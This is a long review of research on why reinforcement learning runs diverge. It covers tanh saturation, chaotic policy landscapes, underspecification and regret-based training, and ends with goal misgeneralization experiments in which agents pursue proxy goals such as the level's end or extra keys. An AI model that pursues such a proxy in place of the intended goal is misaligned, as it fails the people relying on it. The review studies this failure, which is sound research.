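In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) looked for the cause of failed runs. They studied DrQ-v2, a descendant of DDPG that controls simulated bodies from images, on the five DeepMind Control Suite tasks where its results had varied most relative to the mean. They trained 40 agents per task for 1,000 episodes each. On the walking task, the mean return was 769 and the standard deviation 350, but most of that variation came from a few runs. Several agents had not improved after 500 episodes, and most of these never did. The other runs ended with similar returns.

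Initial weights and early experience seem to explain little of the difference in agents' scores. The researchers trained ten pairs of agents on each of five tasks. The two agents in a pair shared their initial weights and their first, randomly collected experience, but had independent randomness from then on. If some starting points were better than others, paired agents should have scored similarly, but the correlation between their scores was close to zero. Ten pairs can't rule out a moderate correlation on any single task, but the result was similar on all five.

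This is compatible with the Breakout experiment, where different initial weights produced the largest final spread. That experiment varied only the initial weights, whereas Bjorck and colleagues fixed them and varied everything else. Different initial weights can be enough to make runs diverge, even if runs with identical initial weights can also diverge.

The researchers then tested other explanations:

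- **Sensitive tasks:** They replaced a growing share of a trained agent's actions with random ones. The return fell gradually, so the tasks did not require near-perfect behavior.
- **Noisy evaluation:** The variation from testing on a limited number of episodes was small compared with the differences between runs.
- **Poor image processing:** They started new agents with image-processing layers from a successful run. The average standard deviation over the five tasks was 174, compared with 181 for ordinary agents.

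They instead found a problem in the last step of the actor network, which passes each raw output x through tanh to squeeze it into the range from −1 to 1. The size of a weight update depends on the slope of tanh, 1 − tanh²(x), which is 1 at x = 0 but only about 0.0002 at x = 5. If the raw outputs become too large, the agent pushes every joint as hard as it can in one direction or the other, and its updates become too small to change this. All the walking agents seemed to begin in this state, and most escaped. In the failed runs, the average size of an action stayed near its maximum throughout training. These agents still tried different actions, because DrQ-v2 adds its exploration noise after the tanh step, but they could hardly learn from the results.

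The fixes support this diagnosis. Adding a small penalty for large raw outputs reduced the standard deviation on the walking task from 350 to 15. Scaling the outputs of the second-to-last layer to a fixed length, in both actor and critic, reduced it to 7. Other common ways of stabilizing training, such as limiting the size of each update or starting with a low learning rate, left the standard deviation above 420. These tests used ten seeds per method. With 40 seeds, an agent that combined the penalty, the scaling and extra early training of its image processing had a standard deviation of 6 on the walking task and a mean return of 964. Across all five tasks, the average standard deviation fell from 181 to 82 and the mean return rose from 405 to 594.

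On a larger set of 21 tasks, the same agent's standard deviation was on average less than half the original, and two further changes for tasks with rare rewards brought it below a third of the original. Performance got worse on two tasks. Much of the remaining variation was on tasks where the agent seldom receives a reward, which suggests a separate problem with finding the reward at all.

In the improved agents, the initial weights, actions and minibatches were as random as before. Random differences between runs therefore don't have to produce large differences in return. The size of the effect depends partly on flaws in the learning system that an engineer can remove, but this particular flaw may not exist elsewhere. Bjorck and colleagues tested one agent on one family of tasks, and when Tanaka and Mahmood applied the scaling method to PPO and SAC, it helped only PPO. The PPO agents in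 CoinRun choose from 15 discrete actions and have no tanh step of this kind at the output.

### Good and bad policies close together

A second loop operates within each episode, where every action changes the situation in which the agent chooses the next one. Fixing the training data does not remove this loop. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (Block, Foster and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with behavior cloning, in which a network learns to predict an expert's actions from recordings. This is imitation rather than reinforcement learning, since the network never receives a reward. The Walker2d recordings covered 1,000 expert episodes of 1,000 steps each, in a simulator with no randomness after the starting position.

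The network's prediction error fell smoothly during training, but its return when it controlled the walker jumped up and down, even between consecutive updates. Giving the network fresh expert data at every step didn't stop the jumps, and neither did changing its size or type. Larger minibatches and smaller updates reduced them, which indicates that minibatch randomness was the cause. A slightly wrong action tilts the body a little, the next action starts from that tilt, and after hundreds of steps the walker may fall. The most effective remedy was a running average of the weights over many updates. Block and colleagues note that the effect appears weaker in reinforcement learning with newly collected data, though they explored this only informally.

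Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, measured a similar sensitivity in reinforcement learning agents. They saved ten policies from each run, with 20 runs each of PPO, SAC and TD3 (another successor of DDPG), for a total of 600 policies. From each saved policy they made 1,000 separate single updates, each with different data, and measured the return of every updated policy. The simulator and the tested policies were deterministic, so all the variation in return came from the updates.

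Policies with the same average return after an update could differ widely in how spread out those returns were. For some policies, up to about 10 percent of single updates cut the return to less than half its most common value. In recordings, updated policies that failed walked exactly like successful ones and collected reward at the same rate until they suddenly misstepped and fell or got stuck. In one Hopper example, two policies earned similar returns, but one hopped upright and the other used a curved gait that was sometimes faster and much less stable.

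The training algorithm also affects how much a policy's weights can change before it can no longer perform its task. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measured this by making random changes to the weights, using simple control problems and small grid worlds. Evolution strategies, which train by testing randomly altered copies of a policy, produced policies that tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO's did, depending on the definition of failure.

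### When the landscape is fractal

Researchers often picture training as an uphill climb on a landscape, where the weights are the position and the return is the height. In *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) proved that under certain conditions this landscape can be so jagged that it has no slope to follow.

Suppose that a tiny change of size δ in the weights leads to a difference of about δ in the agent's situation. In a chaotic system, the difference grows to about δe^(λt) after t steps, where λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. After discounting, the difference in reward at that step is about δ(γe^λ)^t. If λ is smaller than −log γ, these terms shrink, and the total change in return is proportional to δ. If λ is larger, they grow until the two paths are as far apart as the environment allows, which takes about log(1/δ)/λ steps. Discounting has by then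 reduced the value of later rewards to about δ^α, where

α = −log γ / λ.

Changing the weights by δ can therefore change the return by an amount on the order of δ^α. With γ = 0.99 and differences that grow by about 10 percent per step (λ = 0.1), α is about 0.1. Making δ 1,000 times smaller would then only halve the possible change in the return. As δ shrinks, the ratio of the change in return to δ can grow without limit, so the return may not have a slope with respect to the weights.

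The theorem assumes continuous states and actions, episodes that never end, and a system so chaotic that nearby trajectories diverge faster than rewards are discounted. It also gives only an upper limit on how much the return changes, and a constant reward would make the landscape flat in any system. Wang and colleagues point out that the landscape is smooth if episodes have a fixed length and the environment responds smoothly to actions. It is also smooth if the environment has a finite number of states, such as a maze made of cells. The argument therefore applies far better to walking robots than to the mazes used to study wrong goals.

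In their experiments, which evaluated randomly chosen network weights, the landscape of a simple pendulum was smooth. The landscape of the acrobot, a two-jointed pendulum known for chaotic motion, was jagged, with an estimated α of 0.43 at γ = 0.9. Hopper's was nearly straight at γ = 0.8 and became more jagged as γ rose to 0.99. The researchers approximated endless episodes with 1,000 steps, so the plots aren't enough to tell whether a landscape is truly fractal or just very steep, though either would make training unreliable.

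By contrast, Ilyas and colleagues found a fairly smooth landscape when they averaged over many episodes of a TRPO agent on the humanoid task, and a jagged one only when they used few episodes. This is compatible with the fractal plots because TRPO and PPO agents choose their actions partly at random during training, while the plots use policies with that randomness removed. In *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024) showed that random actions smooth the landscape, much as heat spreading through a metal bar evens out its temperature. The smoothing gives the algorithm a usable slope, but it also changes the landscape. Too little randomness leaves the landscape jagged, and too much can remove a narrow peak that represents the best policy.

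### Steering away from unstable regions

Rahn and colleagues tried to avoid fragile policies by testing each TD3 update and rejecting it if it made the policy more likely to collapse after a further update. Forty updates with this check were enough to make collapses rarer, but each check requires many extra trial updates and episodes.

*Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) introduces a method for PPO that needs less computation. The critic predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. The method reduces an action's advantage if this distribution is lopsided or has heavy tails, meaning that extreme outcomes are relatively common. This makes PPO less likely to repeat actions that usually work but occasionally end very badly or very well.

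They trained ten agents per method on four simulated robots and measured how much the return varied after a single update. With the penalty on heavy tails, the standard deviation fell from 799 to 196 on Walker2d, from 234 to 58 on Hopper and from 106 to 77 on Ant, but rose from 265 to 413 on HalfCheetah. Predicting the distribution without the penalty raised the standard deviation on Walker2d to 1,246, so the improvement there came from the penalty.

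Jabs and colleagues suggest that the method helps where PPO's critic fails to track how much the returns vary. The critic's correlation with this variation was 0.74 on HalfCheetah, where ordinary PPO was already the most stable method, and between 0.20 and 0.50 on the other three tasks. Four tasks are a small sample for testing this explanation. The experiment is also limited because it measured how much one agent's return changes after an update, not how far apart separately trained agents end up.

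### From differences in return to differences in goals

A few of these results hint that runs may differ in behavior as well as performance. Rahn and colleagues took pairs of policies trained with TD3 and blended their weights in varying proportions. Blends of two policies from the same run almost always worked, even when hundreds of thousands of updates separated the policies, but many blends of policies from different runs failed. The researchers conjecture that each run specializes in one family of behaviors.

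However, the blend could fail simply because the two runs arranged their units differently. The order of the units inside a network doesn't affect what the network does, so this could happen even if both runs had learned exactly the same behavior. And even if they had learned different gaits, an upright hop and a curved one both move the agent forward.

All of these experiments scored agents on the task they had trained for. Those scores reveal an agent stuck with a saturated tanh function, because its return is low, but they wouldn't distinguish a CoinRun agent that runs to the wall from one that looks for the coin. The feedback loop could plausibly lead agents to diverge in this way, for example if chance determined which image features the critic first associated with the reward and later experience strengthened the association. But none of the experiments tested this, and the loop alone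 gives no reason why training would correct the difference or make it larger.

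## Why equal training reward does not settle the goal

Training can correct a difference between two agents only if the difference affects their reward. When the coin is always at the wall, a CoinRun agent that looks for the coin and one that runs to the wall earn the same reward, so the reward gives PPO no basis for favoring either one.

### Many solutions with one test score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts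 determine only this rate. It is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, but the epidemic peaks with about 30 percent of the population infected at once in the first case and less than 5 percent in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model step by step from a starting guess, the guess for D determined which forecast they got.

The seed sets the starting values of a neural network's millions of parameters. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the seed. On ordinary test photographs, their accuracy averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use inputs that differ from the training data in a chosen way. On heavily pixelated copies of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The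 standard deviation was 0.8 points for altered contrast, 0.7 for motion blur and 0.3 for altered brightness. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the corrupted ones.

This qualifies Tanaka and Mahmood's finding of a narrow spread in supervised learning. They measured the spread on data similar to the training data, where the 50 classifiers also agreed closely.

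An example from language models comes closer to showing a difference in goals. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT from scratch with five seeds, then trained each copy further with 20 seeds to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 resulting models scored between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. In some models, the ratings had a correlation of 0.7 with the real share of women in each profession, while in others the correlation was only 0.3. The models therefore differed in how much they relied on associations between gender and profession, a shortcut they had not been asked to use.

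D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, where the wrong solution scores best on the training data. In their example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they thought were cancerous, and a network trained on the photographs relied on the marks. Any model with the best possible score on those photographs would have used the ink, so retraining with another seed wouldn't help. If the procedure is underspecified, some runs may still produce a good model.

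All the seeds can agree even when a problem is not well specified. Retraining samples only the solutions that a particular procedure tends to reach, which is why D'Amour and colleagues call it a conservative test. For example, the original CoinRun levels fit "get the coin" and "go to the end" equally well, yet Langosco and colleagues saw much the same misdirected behavior in every seed they tried.

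### Not knowing which environment this is

When a reinforcement learning agent trains on a limited set of levels, the strategy that works best in training may not work best on new levels. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, illustrate this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95 percent of the time in any zoo, or it can follow a hand-drawn map. With a small number of training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so it learns to follow the map. In a new zoo, it may misread the drawing. If it reads fewer than 95 percent of new maps correctly, peeking would have worked better, even though it was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

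The map shows exactly where the otters are, so nothing is hidden from the robot in the usual sense, but the robot has too little evidence about how maps correspond to zoos. Ghosh and colleagues model this by imagining all the environments that are consistent with the training levels. At the start of each test episode, one of them is drawn at random, weighted by how plausible it is, and the agent has to act without being told which. They call this the epistemic POMDP (a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a task in which the agent cannot see everything that matters). If the plausibility weights are right, an agent's average return in this imaginary task equals its expected return at test time.

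The best policy for the imaginary task can be very different from the best policy for any one environment. Ghosh and colleagues show this with a game in which an agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses what it is until it is right, losing one point for every wrong guess. A DQN agent learned to name the training pictures, but when it got a new picture wrong, it repeated the same wrong answer until the episode ended.

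Suppose the evidence makes "shirt" 80 percent likely and "coat" 20 percent likely. An agent that always answers "shirt" never gets the right answer in one episode out of five. One that tries "shirt" and then "coat" makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average. An agent without memory can't rule out answers it has already tried, but it can answer at random. If late wrong guesses count as much as early ones, it does best by weighting each answer by the square root of its probability. It then answers "shirt" two thirds of the time and "coat" one third, and makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal in one of the plausible environments can do arbitrarily worse at test time than the best policy for the whole set. General-purpose methods for making an agent act more randomly can do just as badly.

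A proposed remedy called LEEP trains four PPO policies on overlapping random subsets of the training levels and penalizes each for differing from a combined policy. With 200 training levels and five seeds, it achieved higher reward than ordinary PPO on new levels of Maze and two other Procgen games. On a fourth game, its reward was about the same but varied less between seeds.

These tests used new levels of the same kind, but the same reasoning applies to goals. In CoinRun, "the coin gives the reward" and "the end of the level gives the reward" are both consistent with everything the agent has seen. A cautious agent would touch the coin wherever it found it and, if the episode went on, continue to the end. Ordinary training does not favor this habit, because the coin is at the end of every training level and the habit would not change the agent's reward.

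### How a wrong goal can pass for a good solution

Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalize the case where a few training levels do separate the two goals. In these distinguishing levels, pursuing the proxy goal can reduce return by more than C. Their share rises from α in training to β afterwards.

The analysis scales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and assumes that training finds a policy whose average return on the training levels is within a tolerance ε of the best possible. This tolerance represents the shortfall in return that remains when training ends, rather than a parameter that someone sets.

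Theorem 1 concerns the case α ≤ ε. It states that there is then a policy π with three properties:

- Its average return in training is within ε of the best possible.
- After the distribution shift, it is optimal for the proxy goal.
- After the shift, its average return on the intended goal is more than βC below the best possible.

The proof constructs π one level at a time, which is possible because in this setting the agent can see which level it is in. In a non-distinguishing level, π acts optimally for the proxy goal. By definition, this is also optimal for the intended goal, so π loses nothing. In a distinguishing level, π follows a behavior that is optimal for the proxy but loses more than C on the intended goal. Such a behavior exists by definition. Since π can't lose more than 1 in any level, its average loss in training is at most α, which is no more than ε. After the shift, π loses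 more than C in a share β of the levels, so its average loss is more than βC.

Suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese, ignoring discounting, in mazes where the cheese is in the top-left corner 99 percent of the time. A mouse that always goes to that corner and stays there earns 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 on average in training. The best possible average is 1, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best may still produce this mouse. If the cheese is then away from the corner in every maze, the mouse earns 0.

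A gap of 0.01 would also be very hard to notice by comparing runs, because PPO runs with identical settings usually differ by far more. If α is zero, there is no gap, and even a perfect optimizer (ε = 0) could return the corner-seeking mouse.

When α is larger than ε, the theorem no longer applies, but the danger shrinks gradually as α grows. A mouse that ignores the cheese in a share q of the distinguishing levels loses αq in training reward, so it stays within the tolerance if q is at most ε/α. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, q can be as high as 0.2. A mouse at this limit would miss the cheese a fifth of the time once every level is distinguishing, assuming the new levels are of the same kind as the distinguishing levels in training.

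### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Training does not correct the corner-seeking mouse because its failures are rare and barely lower its average return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore consider a different training objective, minimax expected regret. A policy's regret in a level is the best return any policy could earn there minus its own return. A second program, the adversary, can choose the mixture of levels that gives the agent the highest expected regret, and the agent is trained to make that maximum as low as possible.

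According to Theorem 2, any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best possible return on the intended goal after the shift, whatever α and β are. Since the agent sees which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, including the one after the shift. In the example, the adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese away from the corner, where the corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1. A tolerance of 0.02 now excludes that mouse, even if such mazes make up one training level in a million.

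The adversary needs to select levels with high regret, not just low return. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had it select for low return, about 80 percent of its collection came to consist of mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. No agent can reach the cheese in such a maze, so the regret is zero and the agent learns nothing from it. The agents trained this way did badly even in ordinary levels.

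The guarantee holds only if the agent can train in distinguishing levels once the adversary has found them. No one needs to know the proxy goal or list those levels in advance, but the simulator must be able to produce them. If the designers of a maze never thought of moving the cheese, the theorem offers no protection. The guarantee also fails if the reward is wrong in these unusual levels, even if it is right everywhere else.

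The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't see everything relevant about a level. If some mazes hide the cheese behind one of two identical doors and let the mouse open only one, no policy can have a worst-case regret below 0.5. A mouse that heads for the corner half the time in ordinary mazes also has a regret of 0.5 there, so it meets the minimax criterion as well as any policy can. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, showed that learning stalls once an agent reaches the lowest possible worst-case regret, because the adversary keeps choosing levels where the agent can't improve over those where it still could. With their algorithm, ReMiDi, the agent keeps learning past this point.

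### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both theorems with PPO agents in 13-by-13 mazes. In "cheese in the corner", the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner. In "cheese on a dish", the cheese and dish share a cell in ordinary levels, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In "keys and chests", the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it makes sense to pick up every key. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that values keys for their own sake makes long detours to collect keys it can't use.

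The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 percent to 10 percent, and also tried 0 and 100 percent. They tested every agent on distinguishing levels. Ordinary training, which draws levels at random from the fixed mixture, gave these results:

| Environment | Seeds per setting | Steps per run | Share at which ordinary training stopped misgeneralizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 8 | 200 million | About 10% |
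| Cheese on a dish | 3 | 200 million | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 5 | 400 million | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels. In distinguishing levels they earned little of the real reward but scored highly on the proxy goal, so this was goal misgeneralization rather than a capability failure. The two shares of about 10 percent are high compared with CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues found that 2 percent was enough.

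If ε reflects unfinished optimization, longer training should help, and on the dish levels it partly did. When distinguishing levels had a 0.1 percent share, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past 200 million steps. When distinguishing levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training achieved less than most of the regret-based methods did in 200 million. Each of these curves is based on three seeds.

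The regret-based methods approximate the adversary by storing 4,096 levels in which the agent's estimated regret is high and training the agent on levels from that store. One method, robust prioritized level replay, stores only levels drawn from the ordinary mixture. The other, ACCEL, also copies stored levels and moves the walls or the mouse's starting position in the copies. In the main experiments, these edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could produce more distinguishing levels from one already in the store.

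Both methods need an estimate of the best return possible in a level. The researchers tried the highest return the agent had earned there, which requires no special knowledge, and an exact value calculated from the shortest paths through the maze.

In the corner levels, all the regret-based methods avoided misgeneralization when distinguishing levels had a 1 percent share, where ordinary training failed, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact values was the most robust, avoiding misgeneralization in all three environments at every share above zero, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000. It can't be used unchanged in a more complicated environment, because it needs the best possible return, which nobody can calculate there.

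All of the methods need some levels that distinguish between the goals, and the replay method can't create these levels itself. When their share was zero, ACCEL succeeded only if the researchers let its edits move the cheese freely or change the numbers of keys and chests, which let it create them.

ACCEL with estimated values also failed in keys and chests, where it did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an agent that wastes time on keys rarely earns a high return there by luck. The highest recorded return is then lower than what a better agent could earn, so the level appears to have low regret and the adversary passes over it. This problem disappeared with exact values.

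The return curves show means over the 8, 3 or 5 runs with a band of one standard error. This shows where the average behavior changes, but not how many agents learned the wrong goal. The researchers also mapped how well agents did with the cheese in each of 122 positions in a single maze. These maps show blind spots, which are cheese positions where an agent fails although it succeeds with the cheese elsewhere. Each map covers only the first of the eight seeds, so it isn't clear whether a blind spot results from the training method or is specific to that one agent.

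### What picks the goal

Theorem 1 shows that a wrong goal is possible, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they don't model which policy training will find. If ten mice were trained with different seeds, the theorem would hold whether all of them, four of them, or none went to the corner.

The goal an agent learns depends partly on inductive bias, the tendency of the network, training algorithm and input format to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A strong bias can lead every seed to the same proxy goal. If the bias is weak, the goal may depend on the initial weights and early experience, and so differ between seeds.

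An extra experiment with the dish shows that a small bias can matter a lot. The agent receives the maze as a stack of grids, one marking the walls, one the mouse, one the cheese, and so on. In the main experiments, the researchers marked the cheese on one grid and the dish on six identical grids to make the dish more prominent. When they marked each on a single grid, even ordinary training was fairly robust when only a small share of levels were distinguishing. Adding more copies of the dish made ordinary training much more likely to fail. The levels, the reward and α were the same in all versions, and so was everything that Theorem 1 depends on.

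If the version with one grid each has no distinguishing levels, cheese and dish are always in the same place during training, so their grids are identical. The initial weights for both grids come from the same distribution, so for any set of weights that leads to a cheese-seeking mouse, the set with the two grids' weights swapped is equally likely and leads to a dish-seeking one. The preference averaged over all seeds must therefore be exactly even. This symmetry doesn't determine whether each mouse is indifferent, perhaps going to whichever object is closer, or whether half of them firmly prefer cheese and the other half the dish.

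Real features are seldom so evenly matched, and it's hard to predict which one an agent will favor. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that most of 100 agents, each trained with its own seed to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line, favoring color over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency. Their maze agents learned to reach an object such as a red cross and then faced pairs of other objects, and shape usually influenced their choices more than color did. The cross shape attracted them most and the color black least. A bias toward one feature may therefore not hold in mazes with different objects and images.

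Brown and Young also trained agents on two target objects in succession. The agents kept some of their attraction to features of the first target even when the second target lacked them. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about whatever was new in the second target. A chance association early in an ordinary run might persist and reduce learning about other features in the same way. However, the researchers chose the first target rather than leaving it to chance. The 108 agents they analyzed for these effects also came from only 12 separately trained starting agents, one for each combination of color and shape. Showing that chance can have the same effect requires many runs with the same training history and different seeds.

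## The first demonstrations of wrong goals in CoinRun and mazes

Langosco and colleagues wanted to show that a deep reinforcement learning agent can learn the wrong goal at all, a more basic point than how chance affects its goal. They called this problem "objective robustness failure" when their paper first appeared in 2021, and "goal misgeneralization" in the version published in 2022. In each of four experiments with modified Procgen games, they trained a PPO agent on one version of a game, changed the game, and watched where the agent went.

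### A coin in a new place

In the CoinRun experiment, touching the coin ended the episode. The coin lay next to the end wall during training and in a random accessible place during the test. In the test levels, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues infer that the agent learned to "move right", which seems easier to learn than "move to the coin". They later ran a test with a wall that the agent could walk through, to distinguish "move right" from "go to the wall".

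To allow for accidental hits, the researchers measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. If it would touch one in 40 of 100 levels, then collecting 40 visible coins is no sign that it seeks them, but an agent that collects 55 is probably reacting to them. Even agents that had seen the coin only at the end of the level missed it less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin seems to have attracted them a little.

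Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with another training algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory. They averaged the results over ten seeds, with 1,000 test episodes. Their agents earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not, which suggests that these agents ignored it completely. The algorithm, network and coin placement all differed from the original experiment, and any of these could explain the discrepancy.

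The average also limits how many of the ten agents could have sought the coin. If an agent that ignores the coin earns 4 points per episode by accident and one that seeks it earns close to 10, a single seeker among ten would raise the average from 4 to about 4.6. That difference should be visible over so many episodes. Probably all ten agents ignored the coin, although Shah and colleagues don't report their results separately.

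Langosco and colleagues also varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. Randomizing the coin in 2 percent of levels, or about 2,000 of the 100,000, made goal misgeneralization much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further. They counted goal misgeneralization on the test levels but capability failures on the training levels, so the capability figures measure how well the agents played mostly ordinary levels, not how often they died when the coin was somewhere unusual.

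Shah and colleagues widened the range of coin positions instead. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level learned to collect it wherever it was placed, so they didn't need examples from every part of the level to learn the intended goal.

### Cheese in the corner

In the first maze experiment, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training and in a random place during the test. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

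A simple habit of moving up and right can't explain how the agent reached the corner. Procgen mazes have no loops, so only one direct route leads there from the mouse, and that route may turn down or left. The agent had to solve the maze to reach the corner, even though it was the wrong destination. This makes the corner a more convincing goal than "right" in CoinRun, where a tendency to press one direction, combined with good reflexes, would take an agent most of the way through a level.

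The researchers then trained agents with the cheese anywhere inside a square region in the top right corner, and varied the size of that region from 1 to 16. As the region grew, agents did better in mazes with the cheese in a random place, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because going to the corner no longer guaranteed a reward.

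But an agent can do very well in such training by heading for the corner first and looking for the cheese once nearby. With a 5-by-5 region, the agent must recognize cheese, since the corner square is usually empty. It gains almost nothing from recognizing cheese on the other side of a large maze, because cheese never appears there. The learned behavior may therefore be close to optimal in training, even though just going to the corner is not.

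The maze agents appear to have needed much more variety than the CoinRun agents, but the experiments varied different things. A few of the coins in CoinRun could be anywhere, whereas the cheese in the maze always stayed within its region, however many levels the agent saw. Distant examples might matter more than the number of examples, though Shah and colleagues' agents succeeded without distant coins. Procgen also generates mazes so small that a 5-by-5 region covers them completely, so the maze agents had practice at finding cheese anywhere in a small maze. This practice didn't fully carry over to large mazes.

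### A yellow gem or a red line

In CoinRun and the corner maze, the agent could follow either an object or a position. To remove position as a cue, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed randomly in the maze. In the test, they replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, each in a random place. The agent went to the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102), not counting cases where it had to pass through the red line to get there. It occasionally got stuck in a corner.

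The researchers conclude that the agent generalized by color instead of shape. The training reward fits "reach yellow things" and "reach lines" equally well, so this is goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to reach lines.

The gem and the line differ in more than color and shape. One may cover more pixels or stand out more against the background in a 64-by-64-pixel image, so the agent could favor the gem because it is easier to notice. Testing one agent on one pair of objects can't distinguish these explanations, which is a reason to repeat the training many times and vary the objects, as in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*.

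### More keys than chests

The last experiment tests a goal that is only a means to an end. It uses keys and chests, a maze game Matthew Barnett suggested in 2019. The agent earns a reward only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the key icons in the top right corner of the screen, which show how many keys it is carrying.

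Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that keys are an attractive proxy because an agent encounters them more often than it receives a reward. Much of the behavior would also fit the rule "collect all the keys, then open the chests." An agent that followed this rule would eventually open every chest, so it would still be pursuing the intended goal, though inefficiently. With a discount factor of 0.999, a detour of 50 steps reduces the value of a later reward by only about 5 percent.

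The agent lost far more reward in the episodes it spent chasing icons. However, an agent that mistakes a picture of a key for a key has a perception problem as well as a wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also found it hard to define the proxy goal precisely in their grid-world version, so they instead reported the average number of keys the mouse was carrying.

The agent's average return was much lower in the test levels than in the training levels. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the best possible return depends on how many chests the agent can open in a level, which can differ between training and test, so the agent's path is better evidence here than its return.

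### What "consistent across seeds" covers

Langosco and colleagues state that the behavior in each experiment was consistent across multiple training seeds, but they do not give the number of seeds or the results for each one. "Consistent" could mean that every agent missed nearly the same share of coins, or only that every agent missed many of them. If one agent ran past 60 percent of the displaced coins and another past 95 percent, both would support the claim that agents learn the wrong goal, but the difference would matter for predicting the next training run.

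The sample sizes in the paper are numbers of test episodes or images. The figure of 89 percent describes what the paper calls "an RL agent", and the 102 cases measure that agent's preference fairly well but give no information about agents trained with other seeds. Suppose half of all seeds produced agents that strongly prefer the gem and the other half produced agents that strongly prefer the line. A team that trained a single agent would find a clear preference either way, and could not discover the other kind of agent by running more test episodes.

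The maze experiment with different cheese regions may also have trained only one agent per region size. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the trained networks from that work in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* and listed 15, one for each region size from 1 to 15. If the published results came from these networks, a difference between two neighboring sizes could be due to the seed as easily as the region. The general trend is more reliable, because random differences between runs are unlikely to correlate with region size across the whole range.

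Each run took about 30 hours on a V100, a GPU common in research at the time, so fifteen networks required about 450 GPU hours. Ten seeds for each region size would have required 4,500 GPU hours, or just over six months on a single GPU. Labs can train many agents in parallel, but this doesn't reduce the total cost of the GPU hours, which may be why early studies of wrong goals relied on so few agents.

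Even researchers who trained several agents didn't always report how the agents differed. In a grid world with apples, shields and monsters, Shah and colleagues trained ten agents per setting, discarded the best and worst, and averaged the other eight. This makes the average more stable but removes the two runs most likely to show a wide spread. In another grid world, where an agent chops trees that grow back more slowly as they become scarce, they plotted one randomly chosen run and said that other seeds showed the same phenomenon.

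Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) analyzed a CoinRun agent in *Understanding RL Vision* and published its weights. Langosco and several of his coauthors tested this agent in levels where the coin had been moved, and it also ignored the coin and ran to the end unless it hit the coin by accident. This is only one more run, but it makes some detail of their own training code a less likely cause of the result.

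### The critic's wall and the actor's direction

The CoinRun agent's behavior was consistent with several possible goals, so Langosco and colleagues examined its critic, which estimates future reward. They compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but a visible coin made no significant difference at any stage.

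The researchers also mapped how strongly each pixel influenced the critic's estimate. The wall at the end of the level stood out at least as much as the coin. These maps are hard to interpret, since even saws sometimes appeared to raise the estimate. The researchers acknowledge that the coin may still have had some influence.

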